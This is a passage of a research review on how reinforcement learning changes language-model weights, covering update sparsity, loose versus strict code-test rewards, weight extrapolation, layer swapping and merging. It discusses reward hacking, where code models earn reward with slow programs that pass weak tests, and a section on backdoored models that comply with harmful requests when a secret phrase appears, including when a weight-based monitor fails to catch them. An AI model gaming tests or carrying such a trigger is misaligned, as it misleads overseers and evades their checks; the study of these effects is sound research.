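Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. With one algorithm, the new model scored 72.2% on a maths test, against 69.8% for the original. About 90% of the two models' weights matched within the same tolerance, and all matched within 0.0001.

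Later work disputed the size of the effect and its cause. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed tolerance is therefore an unreliable test of whether a weight has changed. They used a relative tolerance, which amounts to testing for exact equality, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured two of the same models with the fixed tolerance, and comparing the two papers shows how much the choice of tolerance affects the result.

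| Model | Unchanged, fixed tolerance | Unchanged, relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that 72% of the weights in one training run never received an update. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found instead that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same because the updates are too small to survive rounding. A weight w has to move by roughly |w|/256 to reach a new bfloat16 value, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so changing the rounded value takes around 13 updates in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where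 these updates add up.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that most of the sparsity disappears when they raise the learning rate. They do not think rounding explains everything, because different training runs tend to change the same weights. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. In one layer of a model trained further with five combinations of data and algorithm, the overlap averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. They attribute the additional overlap to the structure of the model before reinforcement learning.

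Larger weights need larger updates to change after rounding, so whether a weight shows up as changed depends partly on its size. The set of changed weights therefore does not identify the circuit that learned something.

### Training with loose and strict tests

Comparing two models that differ only in their reward can isolate more than comparing one model before and after training. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, using models that solve programming-contest problems. A model rewarded only for passing tests with small inputs can receive full reward for slow programs that run out of time or memory on large inputs.

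The researchers trained a separate copy of one model with each of six rewards, using the same starting weights and problems. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, the next four raised the limit tenfold each time, and the strictest used every test. The main model had 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, and the researchers repeated parts of the study with a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the larger model in three settings: writing a program after reasoning, running code along the way, and working in a terminal with files.

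They then tested every model on new problems, using the full set of tests for each. On hard problems, stricter rewards changed how the models failed but had little effect on the share of problems solved. The table gives averages over three runs of the 32-billion-parameter model in the reasoning setting.

| Failure on hard problems | Trained on inputs under 1,000 characters | Trained on all tests |
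|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the time or memory limit | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answer or crash | 37.5% | 49.0% |

One problem is to find where horizontal bars falling down a grid come to rest. The model with the loosest reward eventually simulated the fall step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model with the strictest reward tried a faster method that used a more complicated data structure and got the wrong answer all five times.

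A slow program may also contain a bug that the time limit hides. When the researchers gave the slow programs 100 times as long, 16% to 40% passed every test. They had a language model judge the programs that still timed out or crashed. In total, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures, but the trade-off remained.

### Moving along the weight difference

Zheng and colleagues next made new models from the weights of the loosely and strictly trained ones:

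θ_α = θ_loose + α(θ_strict − θ_loose)

Setting α to 0 gives the loose model, and setting it to 1 gives the strict one. Other values interpolate or extrapolate the weights of these two models without further training. If a weight is 0.10 in the loose model and 0.12 in the strict one, it becomes 0.11 at α = 0.5 and 0.14 at α = 2.

Interpolated models had the same trade-off between failures as the models trained on intermediate rewards, and extrapolation extended it. Above α = 1, the models exceeded resource limits even less often than the strict model but gave more wrong answers. Below α = 0, the reverse happened. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5 and fell at more extreme values, mainly because the models ran out of tokens before producing a usable answer. The pattern held in all three settings, although the 7-billion-parameter model could not be extrapolated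 as far.

On 141 problems that both models solved, the model at α = 2 also wrote programs that ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). The speed-up was 1.30 where the strict model's program took more than a second. A language model compared the faster programs with the slower ones and attributed about 48% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures.

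Zheng and colleagues propose this as a way to suppress reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. They train one model with a reward that encourages the behaviour, subtract its weights from those of a better-trained model, and continue in that direction. The evidence for control is strong, but the direction also affects correctness. On hard problems, changing α mostly replaces one kind of failure with another. Of these problems, 47% were solvable at some values of α but not at others.

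### Where the weights changed and where behaviour changed

The researchers looked for the source of this effect in the weight difference between the loose and strict models, and found little structure. Apart from the first two layers, which changed less, every layer had a nearly equal share of the total squared change. The change within layers was also spread across many directions, with the ten largest singular values accounting for only 10% to 19% of the squared change.

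Swapping layers gave very different results. Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models with some layers from the loose model and the rest from the strict one, and tested them on hard problems.

| Layers swapped | Share of the network | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 (0–15) | 25% | Almost none |
| Middle 32 (16–47) | 50% | Full shift, or slightly more |
| 8 of the middle layers (24–31) | 12.5% | About half the shift |
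| Last 16 (48–63) | 25% | Almost none |

All the hybrids solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the problems, so the swaps changed how the model failed without breaking it. Layer swapping resembles activation patching, but it replaces weights, so it applies to every input.

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect because the effect also depends on direction. For small changes,

change in behaviour ≈ sum over layers of G · ΔW

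where G is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to a layer's weights. Suppose that two layers have two weights each:

| Layer | ΔW | G | G · ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 5 |

Both changes have length 1 and both gradients have length 5, but only the change in layer B affects the behaviour. A change can have no effect because the changed weights are never used on the layer's inputs, as with the weight on r in the imaginary maze unit, or because later layers don't use the result. A change may also affect something other than the behaviour under study, such as the wording of an explanation.

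In a large layer, a small useful change can be easy to miss among the others. With a million weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.001 with the gradient. If 1% of the squared change is aligned with the gradient and the rest is random, the aligned part has about a tenth of the total length but around 100 times the effect of the rest.

Chance variation between training runs could account for much of the even spread of weight changes in the code models. Zheng and colleagues trained with several random seeds to check behaviour, but they do not report the weight difference between two runs with the same reward. If that difference were just as large and evenly spread, most of the change between the loose and strict models would probably not come from the reward.

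The swaps narrow the search to the middle layers, but they don't show what those layers compute. They also cover only one trade-off, and another behaviour that differs between the two models could depend on the first or last layers.

Work on single directions gives another reason to distinguish the size of a weight change from its effect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that keeps only the largest singular component of each matrix's weight difference and scales it up to the size of the whole difference. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that existing research found that a model with only this rescaled component reasons almost as well as the fully trained one. If the component holds 4% of the squared size of the weight difference, the test makes it five times larger,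 since 1/√0.04 = 5. The result therefore suggests that one direction can be enough to produce the improvement when scaled up, but not that it produces most of the improvement at its original size.

### When combining models fails

Zheng and colleagues' two models shared their starting weights, training problems and algorithm, and models with less in common may not combine as well. Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter maths models that different teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model with lower accuracy on grade-school maths problems than the average of the two originals. The same methods improved a pair of models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

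The weight changes of the two reinforcement-learning models were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that different runs change many of the same weights, because changes to the same weights can be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run finds its own shortcut and that averaging weakens both shortcuts. Their evidence does not isolate the cause, because it comes from a few published models whose training differed in several ways.

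### More active connections after training

Another approach compares activity inside the model before and after reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. One model in each pair had only supervised training, and the other had further training with GRPO, PPO or DPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which the developers in this case refreshed only periodically.

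Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. Zhang and colleagues treated every link from an earlier block to a later one as an edge, and scored its importance as

score = −(gradient of the loss at the later block's input) · (the earlier block's output)

This estimates how much the loss would change without that edge, where the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. The analysis used only questions that both models answered correctly at similar length, and cut off the answers at a fixed fraction of the average length.

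Three measures summarize the scores. Activation intensity is their average absolute value. Information complexity is the entropy of their distribution, which is higher when the scores are spread over more of the range. Kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores. The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model pair | Further training | Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
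|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | 6.71 → 7.72 | 0.160 → 0.264 | 766 → 560 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

The Distilled-Qwen figures come from shorter excerpts because longer ones needed too much memory. Intensity rose by 13% to 20% in the first three pairs, and the distribution became less concentrated on a few edges. Results on two other maths datasets were broadly similar, with some exceptions when the excerpts were very short.

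Activation intensity multiplies an activation by a gradient, so it can rise when later blocks become more sensitive, even if the activations stay the same. The two models in a pair also wrote different answers, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the text. Complexity and kurtosis overlap, since both respond to extreme edges.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to the variety of answers a model generates during GRPO and PPO, and report that changing the sampling randomness had the effects they expected. The contrast with DPO is weaker evidence, because the only DPO pair also came from a different starting model. The averages don't show which edges help with mathematics, or whether the extra activity causes the better answers. Ablating the edges that became stronger would be a more direct test.

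### Monitoring activations along weight directions

Researchers can also use weight differences to choose which activations to monitor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) split the weight difference of a matrix into singular components σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, as Oozeer and colleagues did with a probe's weights. Each u_i is a direction in which training changed the matrix's output. Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model processes ordinary text, their program records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include the new value.

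The monitor was tested on five models that other researchers had trained by PPO with poisoned human feedback. The models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The monitor flagged over 99% of prompts with the phrase, on average, and under 1% of ordinary ones. A method that measured the size of the difference between two models' activations flagged between 11.5% and 97.4% of prompts with the phrase, depending on the model, with a 2% false alarm rate.

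Starting from weights had the clearest advantage in one of these models. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, separated prompts containing the phrase from other prompts when the data included 313 examples of the phrase, but failed with only 10. The weight difference provided a direction that separated them without any examples of the phrase.

The monitor works only if the changed behaviour produces unusual activations along one of the chosen directions. In models trained by other methods to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36% and 95% of answers about those topics. It can't detect a secret phrase that no one has used, and if the phrase is common in the ordinary text, the recorded range will already include its effect. Monitoring more directions also raises the chance of a false alarm. With t directions and n inputs, the probability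 that the latest input sets a new high or low along any of them is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, t is 1,280, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, though the real rate may be much lower.

The code models would be a harder test because their weight difference was spread over many directions. The top 20 directions might therefore miss the trade-off between speed and correctness, but they might also capture it, since even a small component can have a large effect.

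### Comparing weight steering with activation steering

Zheng and colleagues call their weight difference a steering vector, but they did not compare it with steering the same models' activations. The closest comparison is in *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026), which concerns models fine-tuned with small added weight matrices called adapters, not by reinforcement learning.

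Simple steering vectors often interfere with one another when a researcher combines several behaviours, while adapters often combine well. Kunda and colleagues therefore turned the adapters into steering vectors. If s is the strength of an adapter and h(x, s) is a layer's activations for input x, then for small s

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s × (rate of change of h at s = 0)

The rate of change differs between inputs, so the conversion averages it over a dataset to get a fixed vector. Suppose an adapter adds 0.2s to a weight that multiplies an input x. The activation changes by 0.2s when x is 1 and by 0.6s when x is 3, so the vector averaged over these two inputs adds 0.4s in both cases. The conversion also ignores any curvature, which matters more as s grows.

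Kunda and colleagues report that these vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing activation-steering methods. They also developed a method for combining adapters, which reduces both sources of error. The results suggest that weight changes can be a good source of steering vectors, but the averaging discards the part of a weight change that depends on the input. That part could be important in code models, where the same weight change may have to make the model choose a faster algorithm for one problem and keep a simple program unchanged for another.

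### What carries over from game agents

Patching, ablation and swapping can show which parts of a language model affect its behaviour, as they did in the maze and Sokoban agents. Edits that are too strong also fail in similar ways. Scaling the Sokoban agent's kernels too far trapped its plan in a loop, and extrapolating the code models too far made them run out of tokens.

The detailed channel labels do not transfer to language models, because a language model's activations have no counterpart to the Sokoban board against which researchers could check each label. The code study located a behaviour in 32 layers with billions of weights, which is much less specific than finding the kernels that extend a path by one square. Parameter decomposition might narrow the search, but it has so far worked best on much smaller models.

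The method of comparing two rewards could also be useful for studying maze agents. Researchers could continue training two copies of one trained agent, one with the cheese always in the corner and the other with the cheese placed anywhere. Swapping layers between the copies would show which layers affect the choice between cheese and corner, and extrapolating from their weights might produce an agent that goes to the cheese more reliably than either copy. Because the agent is small and some of its channels are already labeled, researchers would have a better chance of working out what the important weight changes do than in a language model.
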